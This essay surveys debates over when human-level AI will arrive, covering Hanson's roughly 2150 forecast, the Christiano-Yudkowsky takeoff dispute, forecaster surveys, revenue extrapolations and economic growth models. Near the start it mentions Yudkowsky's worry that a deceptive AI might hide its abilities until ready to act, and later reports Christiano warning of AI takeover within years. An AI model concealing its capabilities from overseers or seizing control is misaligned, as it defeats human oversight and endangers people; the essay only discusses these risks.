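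Late in 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about this in a series of posts and chats. Yudkowsky didn't accept world output as the measure, because he thought growth could look normal until AI destroyed the world. Regulators can keep a useful technology off the market for years, so he thought the world might end before the average person could buy a self-driving car. A deceptive AI might also hide what it could do until it was ready to act.

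They returned to chimpanzees and humans, and Christiano had a new reply. He argued that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so a small change could hugely improve an ability that nothing had yet improved. The blogger summarising the debate compared this to a company that makes excellent products for years before someone notices it has no sales department. Christiano expected fewer such neglected gains in AI, because AI companies want their systems to be useful and will take any easy improvement they can find. Yudkowsky answered that humans had still gone from chipping hand axes to building nuclear plants without evolution selecting for the latter, so some designs must bring many skills at once.

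AlphaGo divided them in a similar way. Yudkowsky saw it as an example of sudden progress. Christiano thought it had been sudden because too few people were working on Go to fill in the intermediate steps, and he expected fewer such jumps once investors put hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars into AI. On his view, gradual progress depends on how much people spend, a condition that was not part of Hanson's argument from citations and locomotives. His view also implies that spending that might bring AI sooner would make its arrival smoother.

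Matthew Barnett, a commenter, pointed out that the GPT models had stayed close to an existing trend on a standard test of how well a program predicts text. The writer Gwern replied that nobody could have predicted from that trend what the models would be able to do, or at what score they would become useful. Christiano answered that he was happy to predict jobs and revenue as well, and that Yudkowsky should name some other measure if he didn't like those.

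Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding anything to bet on, because both expected fairly steady growth for the next few years. Three months later they settled on whether an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which Yudkowsky thought somewhat more likely than Christiano did. The bet could shift opinion only a little, since an AI win would be much stronger evidence of fast progress in mathematics than of a sudden takeoff.

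Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about a third. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave his version of slow takeoff a 69% chance, about four points less than before the debate. In a small survey of readers, where 1 meant full agreement with Christiano and 9 with Yudkowsky, the median answer moved from 5 to 7.

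## The reply to language models and to shorter timelines

After OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, most people who publish AI forecasts moved their dates for human-level AI earlier, some by decades, but Hanson kept his. The table lists his date alongside forecasts from 2022 onwards. *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* collects those up to 2025.

| Forecaster | When | What they forecast | Median |
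|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Probably 2021 or 2022 | A machine that matches most people in every intellectual domain | About 2150 |
| AI Impacts' survey of researchers | 2022 | High-level machine intelligence | 2059 |
| Samotsvety, a team of forecasters | January 2023 | AGI | 2041 |
| AI Impacts' survey of researchers | 2023 | High-level machine intelligence | 2047 |
| AI Impacts' survey of researchers | 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
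| Metaculus community | July 2025 | First general AI system | 2033 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April and May 2026 | AI better than nine in ten professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that can replace all human AI researchers | 2027 |

These people were not all forecasting the same thing. The researchers in the 2023 survey gave 2047 for machines that could do every task and 2116 for machines that could do every occupation, although an occupation is made up of tasks. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* suggests that they may have imagined people keeping a few jobs, such as priest, or may not have thought carefully about the questions. Hanson's date is a century later than the researchers' date for tasks and 34 years later than their date for occupations. The second comparison may be fairer, since he judges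 AI by the paid work it does.

The 2050 in the table looks earlier than it is. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) explains that panellists first gave the chance of AGI before 2100 and then the year they expected if it happened. The median expert put the chance at 80%, with a quarter of that chance falling by 2039, half by 2050 and three-quarters by 2065. Multiplying gives

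- by 2039: 0.8 × 25% = 20%
- by 2050: 0.8 × 50% = 40%
- by 2065: 0.8 × 75% = 60%

The probability therefore reaches 50% in about 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from separate questions. Superforecasters on the same panel also gave 80%, with a median of 2047.

Some forecasters also changed direction. FutureSearch (2026) followed a group of named forecasters and found that most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025. During 2025, several moved them later again, including the Metaculus community and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved their dates earlier.

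The shortest forecasts came that November, after METR, a group that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly thanks to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected an AI in 2027 that a company would choose over the best human research team, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Previously, even the most bullish of them had given only a 50% chance of that happening before 2029.

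That same month, Paul Christiano, who had defended gradual takeoff against Yudkowsky in 2021, told an audience in Toronto that the risk of an AI takeover within three years was high, Forbes Australia reported. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, describes an interview in which Christiano said a takeover might come within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz thought some people were overreacting, and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half.

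### A median of about 2150

Hanson gave his estimate of about 2150 to the magazine Return, which put the same question to five others. His published answer is undated, but he probably wrote it between January 2021, when OpenAI announced the image generator DALL-E, and November 2022, when it released ChatGPT. He names GPT-3 and DALL-E as the systems in the news and doesn't mention ChatGPT.

Being "pretty sure" that human-level AI won't arrive within thirty years, or before about 2052, is compatible with that median. Counting from 2022, the median is 128 years away. If the chance of arrival were the same every year, the chance within thirty years would be

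1 − 2^(−30/128) ≈ 15%

Hanson thinks AI needs many small innovations, which would make an early arrival even less likely. By the calculations above, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the chance of arrival by 2052 at a little over 40%.

His offer to bet on this is awkward to take up, because someone who bets on AI and wins may collect in a world where the money hardly matters. The sceptic could solve this by paying first. Suppose Hanson gives a believer $1,000 today, and the believer repays a larger sum in thirty years if human-level AI hasn't arrived. At 5% interest, $1,000 grows to about $4,320 in thirty years. If Hanson puts the chance of AI at 5%, he comes out ahead on average with any repayment above 4,320 / 0.95, or about $4,550. A believer who puts it at 40% comes out ahead on average with any repayment below 4,320 / 0.6, or $7,200. Both should therefore expect to gain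 from a repayment of $6,000.

Hanson's offer doesn't seem to have led to a bet on those terms, but he lost a shorter-term bet about how much money language models would earn.

### Seventy years of demonstrations

Hanson begins his case with the impressive AI demonstrations of every decade since 1950, including those that misled him in 1983. In *AI risk, again*, Hanson (2023) applied the same reasoning to the alarm over ChatGPT, counting a burst of anxiety about automation roughly every three decades.

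He added that the demonstrations in each burst had revealed unprecedented abilities. New abilities alone therefore can't show that the current boom will end in human-level AI. People who think this boom is different usually point out that machines have never done such things before, but that was also true in 1965 and 1983.

A rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for events that have never happened gives a rough idea of how much this record is worth. After n failures and no successes, the rule puts the chance of success on the next try at 1/(n + 2), and the chance of at least one success in the next m tries at

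m / (n + m + 1)

| | Counting decades | Counting bursts of alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Failures so far | 7 (1950s to 2010s) | 3 (1930s, 1960s, 1990s) |
| Chance that the current one succeeds | 11% | 20% |
| Tries needed for even odds | 8 | 4 |
| When even odds arrive | The 2090s | The 2110s |

So someone who knew only that seven decades of demonstrations had come to nothing could reasonably pick a date around 2100, which is nearer to Hanson's than to most forecasts made since 2020. But that person would also put the chance of success within three decades at 27% (3/11), and so would have less reason than Hanson to feel "pretty sure".

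Critics object that the rule also treats every boom as an identical try. Whenever human-level AI arrives, all the earlier alarms will have been false, so people in the last boom before it will see the same record of failure as people in earlier booms. To tell which boom they are in, they have to look at what the machines can do.

In the 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson asked people who worried about AI whether they would still predict AGI soon if they judged only by how the field looked from outside. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed a test that comes close to answering him. Alex Tabarrok, an economist at Hanson's university, quotes it in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026). Aaronson imagined sending a few weeks of AI news from late 2026 back twenty years and asking his younger self whether it looked like the beginning of a singularity. He thought the answer was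 "yes, absolutely". He called his position an updated version of the sceptical one of 2006.

The test is useful because it stops people from raising the standard each time a machine meets it, but it can still give a false positive. Someone told in 1977 that a computer would beat the world chess champion in 1997 might well have concluded that human-level AI would be close by then, since many people thought chess at that level required general intelligence. But Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas a single language model can now write software, prove theorems and answer questions about law. This breadth is a better reason to treat the current boom as different than any single achievement is.

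Another answer comes from checking forecasts. If the current boom were like the earlier ones, enthusiasts' predictions should have failed badly. Todd found that over the eighteen months to October 2026, AI company leaders were the only group who were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Anyone who expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to eighteen months would have been about right. Todd's own article of March 2025, which critics had accused of repeating company hype, turned out to be too cautious. But this record covers only eighteen months and predictions about the next model or two, so it doesn't show how much further AI has to go.

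*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* argued that the false alarms had no bearing on the question. Like Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor, it held that AI becomes dangerous only once it passes a threshold, somewhere near human ability, so everyone should expect calm until then. If that is right, Hanson's history is not evidence against the theory, but it can't support the theory either, and the theory doesn't predict when AI will reach the threshold. In the comments, the post's writer argued that a program able to plan effectively would probably be simple, and asked why the path to it should be long. This is the old dispute about whether intelligence is a few deep ideas or a large collection of tools.

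### Judging the distance

Hanson blames the false alarms on introspection, which makes human thinking seem simpler than it is. People recognise a face or follow a joke without effort, so they don't notice how much a machine would need in order to do the same.

The history of AI supports him here. But the claim that people misjudge the distance to human-level AI is hard to reconcile with being "pretty sure" of a minimum distance. A forecaster who accepts that claim should widen the range in both directions, which makes arrival within thirty years and arrival in three hundred both more likely.

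It also seems to undermine Hanson's own survey of veteran researchers. His best defence is that if researchers overlook much of the complexity of human thought, they will overestimate the share of the distance they have covered. Their answers of 5% and 10% would then be too high, and the dates estimated from them too early.

Recently, people have often underestimated how quickly AI would improve. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, gives the example of Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI programmer. In October 2025 Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought it would take another decade to make them work. Two months later he tried some new coding agents and said he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer".

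In 2025 people named several things that AI would need before it could do real jobs, such as the ability to keep learning after training. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, noticed that the coding agents of that December became useful without progress on any of these. People who rely on introspection can evidently imagine obstacles as well as overlook them. As far as Wiblin could tell, companies had used more data and computing power until models made few enough mistakes at each step to finish a long job.

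The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is a clearer case because the panellists gave numbers. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, they forecast the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would take. The best model at the time could complete tasks of 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by December. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

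Forecasts like this project the trend in how long a task AI can complete, so they don't depend on introspection in the way Hanson's 1983 judgement did. Their weakness is that nobody knows what length of task corresponds to human-level AI. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had been using task length to predict something narrower, when AI would replace a company's software engineers, but acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that perhaps no finite length would correspond to that.

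Hanson could also take some comfort from how quickly opinion swings. Wiblin recorded an episode explaining why experts' timelines had lengthened during 2025, but they were shortening again by the time he published it. He thinks moods about AI have risen and fallen since 2021 somewhat independently of the technology. A forecaster who moves a date out and back within a year probably can't estimate it well, and Hanson at least avoided that mistake by ignoring both swings.

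### What employers and customers pay for

If demonstrations mislead people, a forecaster needs a measure that is harder to misread, and Hanson uses income. In his answer to Return, he said that far more income went to human workers than to machines, far more to machines than to computers, and far more to computers than to AI, whose share was "rising very slowly".

This measure has advantages. Customers keep paying only for systems that are useful to them, whereas a company can choose which demonstration to show. The measure also covers the whole economy, including the dull jobs that nobody builds a test for. If a machine could do most jobs more cheaply than people, its owner could make a fortune by renting it out, so a large gap between ability and income shouldn't last long in an open economy.

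Wiblin's cautions about the task-length measurements show why someone might trust income more. The tasks are mostly well-specified programming problems, which AI does best. The people METR timed were new to the code, and a regular employee might need as little as a tenth of the time. METR's rule of thumb is that a model always completes a third of the tasks at the edge of its ability, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest, so an employer who needs all of them done can't dismiss the staff yet.

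Income can stay low while ability rises, partly because adoption takes time. In a July 2024 debate with Hanson, the podcaster Liron Shapira pointed out that Waymo's self-driving cars could already drive all over San Francisco, by his recollection about ten times more safely than people, but had displaced few drivers (Shapira 2024, *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*). Drivers' wages would have shown almost no effect from this progress.

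A less obvious problem is that Hanson's measure, which uses income, can understate AI's role when AI is cheap, and machines often replace people because they are cheaper. If human translators charge $50,000 for a year's work, AI does the same amount for $500, and AI does 90% of the translating, then for every hundred years' worth of work AI earns $45,000 (90 × $500) and people earn $500,000 (10 × $50,000). AI's share of the income is about 8%, so Hanson's measure would show it playing a small role in translation when most translators had already lost their jobs.

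So far AI companies have not had to sell quite so cheaply. Wiblin reports that the rent for a 2022 AI chip rose by half in the months after coding agents became popular, even though much better chips were available. That suggests demand is growing faster than supply. While that continues, the companies' income should follow the usefulness of their products fairly closely.

The measure has a further weakness that matters more for dates. A small share says little about the time left unless one also knows how fast it is growing. Suppose AI earns 0.05% of world income, which is roughly what the $50 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic were taking in by mid-2026 amounts to. Ten doublings would bring it to about half:

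0.05% × 2^10 ≈ 51%

| Time for AI's share to double | Time to reach half of world income |
|---|---|
| 15 years | 150 years |
| 5 years | 50 years |
| 1 year | 10 years |

If the share doubles every fifteen years, it reaches half in the 2170s, near Hanson's date, but if it doubles every year, it reaches half in the 2030s. His conclusion therefore depends on the share "rising very slowly", which was a fair description when he wrote it. Wiblin found that the two companies' combined revenue grew at an eightfold annual rate over the first half of 2026.

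Projecting that rate for long would be a mistake. Wiblin calculated that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing as it had that spring, it would equal world output by early 2028. He presents this as a sign of how extreme the trend was, not as a forecast. Growth will probably slow, though it is hard to say when. The fifteen-year row of the table applies only if growth soon slows to a small fraction of that rate.

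Hanson bet that the GPT line of models would bring in less than $1 billion from customers before 2025. Metaculus' *Will Robin Hanson win a bet* (2020), which opened in August, a few months after GPT-3 appeared, asked forecasters whether he would win. He lost by a wide margin. Sherwood News' *The AI revenue race heats up*, citing Bloomberg, puts OpenAI's revenue at $3.7 billion in 2024 alone.

The bet tested his estimate of how quickly AI's share of world output could grow over four years, on the measure he prefers, and his estimate was too low. It did not test whether that share was tiny, because a billion dollars is only about a thousandth of one percent of world output.

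Some forecasters with very early dates now use the same kind of evidence. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues added revenue to the methods they use to estimate when AI will replace software engineers. They also added a method they preferred to revenue, which extrapolates how much AI speeds up engineers at the leading companies. With both additions, their dates became slightly earlier. Hanson had told AI Impacts in 2019 that he wanted to see concrete outside-view models of why AI might come soon, and a revenue projection is about as close to that as anyone has come. Both sides can now use the same revenue figures, but they disagree about whether the level or the growth rate is the better guide.

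### Whether anything else is worth tracking

In the 2024 debate Shapira proposed measuring AI progress by what he called optimisation power instead of by income. By this he meant how many areas AI can work in and how well it reaches goals in each. He thought AI was advancing "like a freight train" by that measure. Hanson replied that he would need a theory of why something other than jobs would matter, and would then have to decide whether he believed it.

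That is a reasonable demand, because optimisation power has no agreed unit and anyone can find impressive examples of it. But Hanson's own series of growth modes begins with the size of animal brains, which produced no income. When Shapira asked about the change of measure, Hanson said he had looked for whatever foreshadowed the next transition, and that big brains had made human culture possible. He was also willing to drop brains and start the series with the human economy.

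If he keeps them, it is hard to see why AI's abilities shouldn't play the same role today. Someone who tracked only food production before humans appeared would have missed the trend that mattered. Shapira went further, arguing that the measurements that would reveal a sudden takeoff don't exist yet and might all come in within a year or even a day. In that case, no trend, including his own, could be used to predict a date.

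They also disagreed about why economies grow, which affects how long AI's income should lag behind its ability. Hanson said growth depends on both inventing things and spreading them, and spreading usually matters more. A farming technique or a machine tool is worth little until many people have copied it, which has always taken years. Shapira answered that one part of a large AI system can pass what it has learned to another part in less than a millisecond. He is right about copying between machines, but most of the delay in earning income comes from customers, regulators and managers, who will learn at about the speed they always have until machines replace them too.

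### Language models or emulations first

Hanson's guess that brain emulation is slightly more likely than language models to reach human level first also affects his timeline. If emulation has about an even chance of getting there first, language models must usually take at least as long as emulation, which he had earlier estimated would take roughly a century.

A reader who disagrees with the guess should therefore change the date too. If someone gives language models a 90% chance of reaching human level first, because thousands of researchers and hundreds of billions of dollars are behind them and very few people work on emulation, then the difficulty of scanning brains has almost no effect on when they should expect human-level AI. The case for 2150 then depends on the claim that language models will improve slowly or stop short of human level, which Hanson bases on the history of demonstrations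 and on income.

### Hanson's statements since ChatGPT

ChatGPT did not noticeably change Hanson's forecast. In *AI risk, again*, published three months after ChatGPT's release, he wrote that if past trends continued, the world economy would probably enter its next transition "sometime in the next few centuries". He named AI as the most likely cause in the same passage, which *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes at length. He expected the transition to last about a decade and another to follow perhaps a year or two later.

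A decade is longer than the "few years at most" Hanson had allowed in 2008, and it matters for his advice on when to act. In a June 2022 blog post, he had asked why people shouldn't wait before working on AI risk. In the 2023 post, he thought ten years would leave plenty of time for the ordinary testing of large computer systems to reveal problems. He again compared early work to preparing for modern weapons centuries in advance, this time in 1500. His critic partly accepted the comparison, but nobody in 1500 expected those weapons within a decade or two, whereas the critic expected dangerous AI within that time.

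"The next few centuries" is also vaguer than 2150. It comes from the growth record, which had given dates for the next transition ranging from 1963 to 2162, so it can't show whether language models have brought AI closer. An essay he published later in 2023 is mostly about whether AI would be dangerous. The part relevant to dates repeats his view that very large single advances are rare.

The debate took place in July 2024, more than a year and a half after ChatGPT's release. Shapira summarised Hanson's position as human-level AI being perhaps a hundred years away, or about 2124. Hanson's own claim was more modest. Asked whether humans might still do some jobs better than AI in 2100, he said this was "not at all crazy". Many people who expect human-level AI much sooner could agree, since humans might keep a few jobs long after machines had taken over most of the others.

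Hanson doesn't seem to have published a revised median since his answer to Return, so about 2150 is still the forecast to judge him by. He gave it before coding agents existed and before AI began to settle famous problems in mathematics. He could say that the mathematics changes little by his measure, because few people earn a living by proving theorems. Coding agents are harder to discount, because companies pay many people to write software and were already paying for AI to do some of it.

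## Newer economic arguments for a slower arrival

While Hanson kept his date of about 2150, other researchers who reason from economic data found new reasons to expect slower change than AI companies predicted. These researchers accept that language models are improving quickly. Some think AI will still need decades to match human workers. Others think it may soon match them at many tasks but will take decades to raise economic growth very much.

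Ege Erdil made the most detailed case for later dates while he was at Epoch AI. His *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025) gave a median of about twenty years until AI could do all remote work, meaning any job a person can do from home on a computer, and about a 30% chance of this happening within ten years. The median falls around 2045, a century before Hanson's date, although remote work is an easier target than every human task.

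### Pricing remote work

Erdil wanted to estimate when AI could do all remote work by extrapolating a trend. No test measures how close AI is to that point, and a system that seems clever may still be unable to replace an employee. Extrapolating labour's share of US income would give a date a century or more away, much as Hanson's income shares do. Erdil preferred revenue, and chose Nvidia's because the chipmaker publishes results every quarter and sells to large technology companies as well as AI laboratories.

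He then needed a level of revenue that would match full automation. He estimated it from what employers pay people to do remote work:

- Labour receives about 60% of US output, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of US wages. Together that is about $7.4 trillion a year.
- The US produces about a quarter of world output, so multiplying by four gives roughly $30 trillion.
- Most other countries have a smaller share of remote jobs, so he reduced the figure to $20 trillion.

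In April 2025, Nvidia was seven or eight years from $20 trillion if its revenue kept growing at the same percentage rate. But since early 2023 its annualised revenue had risen by a fairly steady $20 billion each quarter, and at that pace it would need centuries. Erdil thought centuries was clearly too pessimistic and eight years too optimistic. The revenue of internet companies had doubled about ten times in the 1990s, and after inflation it had doubled at most twice more since. He therefore assumed that the growth rate would fall by about 30% each time revenue doubled. (When revenue rises in a straight line, the growth rate halves with each doubling.)

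### The extrapolation in late 2026

Xinhua (2026) reported in November that Nvidia's quarterly revenue was $115.8 billion (*Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*). That is about $463 billion a year. Annual revenue would have to grow 43-fold, or 5.4 doublings, to reach $20 trillion.

| How revenue grows from November 2026 | Time to $20 trillion | Date |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps doubling every year | 5.4 years | 2032 |
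| The growth rate falls by 30% with each doubling | About 14 years | About 2041 |
| It rises by the same $235 billion every year | About 83 years | About 2110 |

For the middle row, the next doubling takes one year and each later one takes 1.43 (1/0.7) times as long as the one before. The first five take 1 + 1.43 + 2.04 + 2.92 + 4.16 = 11.5 years, and the remaining 0.4 of a doubling takes about two and a half more years.

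The date in the top row has hardly changed since Erdil wrote, because revenue has stayed close to the exponential curve and the slowdown he expected hasn't begun. Nineteen months of fast growth have brought the date in the middle row forward by about a decade. In 2025, the same rule, applied to seven doublings starting at one a year, would have given 26 years, or 2051. The date moved this much because a forecast that assumes a slowdown is very sensitive to when the slowdown starts.

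Nvidia's revenue is also an imperfect measure of how much work AI does. It is mostly what companies spend on chips, and they may be buying far more than their customers will ever pay for. The threshold is uncertain too, because it assumes that AI would cost about as much as the people it replaced. If AI did the same work for a tenth of the wages, the threshold would be $2 trillion, which Nvidia would pass around the end of 2028 at its present growth rate.

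### Why AI workers might be expensive at first

Erdil doubts that AI will be so cheap, because of Moravec's paradox. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers do badly at skills that evolution refined in people over a very long time, such as seeing and moving, and do well at things like arithmetic, which brains did not evolve to do. Erdil estimates that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at research tasks that take many steps. He expects the advantage to keep shrinking as AI takes on work that suits the brain better.

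Erdil concluded that AI would at first need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people it replaced. If a brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, all human brains together perform about 10^25. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together could perform 4 × 10^21, roughly one two-thousandth as many. Erdil projected chip prices twenty years ahead, assumed spending of $10 trillion a year, and got 10^26, ten times the total for human brains. He therefore took twenty years as a reasonable default estimate of when AI's work would overtake people's in economic importance.

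The twenty-year figure again depends on a slowdown in computing growth. If the world's AI computing power tripled every year, it would grow 2,000-fold in about seven years and match that of all human brains combined by the end of 2031.

Erdil also pointed to the chips' revenue. In early 2025 the AI industry earned roughly $10,000 a year for each H100 (Nvidia's leading chip of 2022) or its equivalent, which is close to world output per person. Revenue per chip hadn't risen since ChatGPT appeared, although the models had improved enormously, and he saw no reason to expect a dramatic rise until AI had automated much of the economy. Wiblin reported in 2026 that the rent for a 2022 chip had risen by half. This counts somewhat against Erdil, since customers probably wouldn't pay more for an ageing chip unless its work had become more valuable.

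He acknowledged that AI has advantages a brain lacks. A company can train a model once and run as many copies as it has chips for, and it can use scarce chips to replace its most productive workers first. He thought these advantages would matter more in the long run than at the start.

### Could better software be enough?

Many forecasts of human-level AI before 2030 rely on what Erdil calls a software-only singularity. This is the recursive self-improvement of the 2008 debate, but with a fixed number of chips, so AI systems can improve themselves only by finding better software.

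Erdil thought it unlikely. He doubted that AI would master an AI researcher's job much earlier than other remote work, because the job is messier than writing code and reading results. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so a million extra researchers sharing the same chips might soon run out of useful things to do. And many software improvements seem to work only in very large training runs, so software progress could stall if computing power stopped growing.

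He admitted that these arguments were "not very strong". He gave a roughly 10% chance that, in the next ten years, progress in algorithms would speed up tenfold for at least a few months while the stock of chips no more than doubled.

By November 2026 Erdil was working at Google DeepMind and had moved closer to his opponents' views. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, interviewed him together with Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil now put the chance of a software-only singularity at 10–20% over three years. His earlier forecast was 10% over ten years, or about 3% over three years if spread evenly, so the new one was three to six times as high, though he worded the two differently. In Patel's summary, Erdil gives about a 20% chance of AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%.

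Erdil's median has also moved much earlier, from 2073 in 2023 to about 2045 for remote work in April 2025 and 2040 for full automation in November 2026. The last change was larger than the five years it appears to be, because full automation includes manual jobs and so should come no earlier than the automation of remote work. His early 2025 forecast for economic growth was much later. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, he expected US growth to pass 5% a year only in about 2055 to 2060.

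Like Hanson, Erdil trusts revenue more than demonstrations and expects booms to fade. Both expect growth to become extremely fast once machines can do most jobs, because the economy can then reinvest its output in more chips and factories. Unlike Hanson, Erdil considers how fast AI's revenue is growing as well as how small it is, and he compares computers directly with brains. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* defends that kind of comparison. It cites Ray Kurzweil, who in 1999 combined an estimate of the brain's computing power with the trend in computer hardware and predicted human-level AI in 2029. Forecasters who extrapolated from what programs could do at the time, such as Frey and Osborne in 2013, did not foresee generative AI.

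Erdil also made predictions that people can check soon. He expects that during 2027 AIs will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online games shop, and control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed.

### The weak-links model

Charles Jones's essay in the summer 2026 *Journal of Economic Perspectives* addresses a different question, which is how much the economy gains when machines take over some tasks but not others. Jones starts with two tasks, one easy to automate and one hard, and assumes that production needs both. A company that installs solar panels, for example, needs someone to design each installation and someone to climb on the roof. If E is the amount of design work and H the amount of roof work, output is

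Y = 1 / (1/E + 1/H)

Suppose H is 1 and E starts at 3. The table shows what happens as software does more and more of the design work.

| Design work (E) | Output (Y) | Gain in output | Share of spending that goes to design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | – | 25% |
| 6 | 0.86 | 14% | 14% |
| 30 | 0.97 | 29% | 3% |
| Unlimited | 1 | 33% | 0% |

Even unlimited design work would raise output by only a third, because the company would still have the same people on roofs. Doubling the roof work instead, and leaving design at 3, would raise output by 60%.

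The last column shows a problem with tracking AI by its revenue, as Erdil does. The company uses ten times as much design work as before but spends a much smaller share of its money on it. Computers have followed this pattern. Jones notes that a desktop machine is about 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s, but economists are not 100 million times as productive, since they still have to decide which hypotheses to test. Information technology still accounts for only a few percent of US output. AI could therefore do nearly all remote work while generating far less than $20 trillion in revenue.

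Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give a general formula. If machines become infinitely productive at some set of tasks, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here s is the share of spending that went to those tasks beforehand, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, or how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. In this model, machines can replace people completely within a task, but they can't replace the roof work with more design. In the solar example, σ is 1/2 and s is 25%, which gives 1/0.75, or a gain of 33%.

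| Tasks with unlimited automation | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of output) | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| Half of all paid labour (a third of output) | 11% | 19% | 50% | 238% |
| Half of output | 19% | 35% | 100% | 700% |

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their main value for σ and roughly estimate that cognitive work makes up half of all paid labour. Their draft gives the output gain from automating all of it as 18%, but the formula gives 19%. The journal's managing editor quotes another example from the essay in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). In that example, AI replaces half of all inputs and output rises by 19%, which matches the column for 0.2. The results depend heavily on σ. At 0.75, automating cognitive work more than triples output, and at 1 the gain has no limit.

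Jones and Tonetti also let automation spread over time. In their model, machines help people produce ideas, ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks. If automation continues as it has since 1950, growth in income per person reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some of the tasks. Income becomes infinite in the model because growth speeds up as output rises, as in Yudkowsky's 2008 equation. No real economy could reach that point. The March 2026 draft carried a warning that its numbers might change. About a month later, Jones (2026) gave 13% growth by 2040 for the faster case in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a set of slides for a talk. Jones and Tonetti regard the two cases as extremes and expect something between them.

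The historical part of the model relies on a measurement that Jones and Tonetti call "heroic". They asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken them over in each period. By this measure, machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. The model implies that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. But if automation spread only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

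### Late AI and slow economic effects

The weak-links formula doesn't predict when human-level AI will arrive. Suppose AI could do all cognitive work tomorrow at no cost, and companies took ten years to adopt it fully. With Jones and Tonetti's main value for σ, output would end up 19% higher. That would add about 1.8 percentage points a year to growth, enough to raise American growth from 2% to nearly 4%. It would be the best decade for growth in a long time, but someone looking only at growth figures might conclude that AI was still far from matching people at cognitive work.

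Jones and Tonetti are closer to Hanson's way of thinking when they forecast from history, because they assume that automation will spread at a pace related to its past pace. They suggest that people will keep some tasks, such as running a kindergarten class or rewiring a renovated building, for at least several decades. If machines can't do those tasks until then, human-level AI, defined as AI that can do everything, is also decades away. The model also makes a claim about what happens while some tasks remain, but only the assumption about how long they will remain concerns timelines.

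Other economists expect rapid progress in AI without equally rapid economic growth. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, describe themselves as "extremely bullish on AI" and think an explosion in its capabilities has already begun. But they think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years and suggest 4–5% as a baseline. This is nearly the reverse of Hanson's forecast, in which AI arrives late and growth then becomes extraordinarily fast.

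In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that this leads to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

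The solar company in the weak-links example had adopted the best possible software and still gained little. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are more concerned with companies that have yet to reorganise around the technology. Jones gives electricity as an example. Factory owners gained little from it until they rearranged their buildings around many small motors instead of one large steam engine, which took decades. Hanson would probably agree, since he told Shapira in 2024 that spreading inventions usually matters more for growth than making them.

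The length of such delays depends on whether AI remains a tool that people have to learn to use. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) accepted that a break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement, could invalidate the comparison with electricity. He argued that even then, no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

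### Economists who model an explosion

Anton Korinek, Tom Davidson and two colleagues use similar growth theory, but their model allows much faster growth. It describes a network of technologies in which progress in one field helps researchers in others. Growth can then explode even if bottlenecks remain, provided that machines take over new tasks fast enough. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI in research and development, contrasts this model with that of Jones and Tonetti.

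The disagreement is mostly about speed, since growth can also explode in Jones and Tonetti's model once machines have taken over the last tasks. Korinek's figure of as little as three years is measured from the full automation of AI research, so it doesn't give a date either. Erdil's doubts about whether automated researchers would have enough computing power for their experiments also apply to Korinek's figure.

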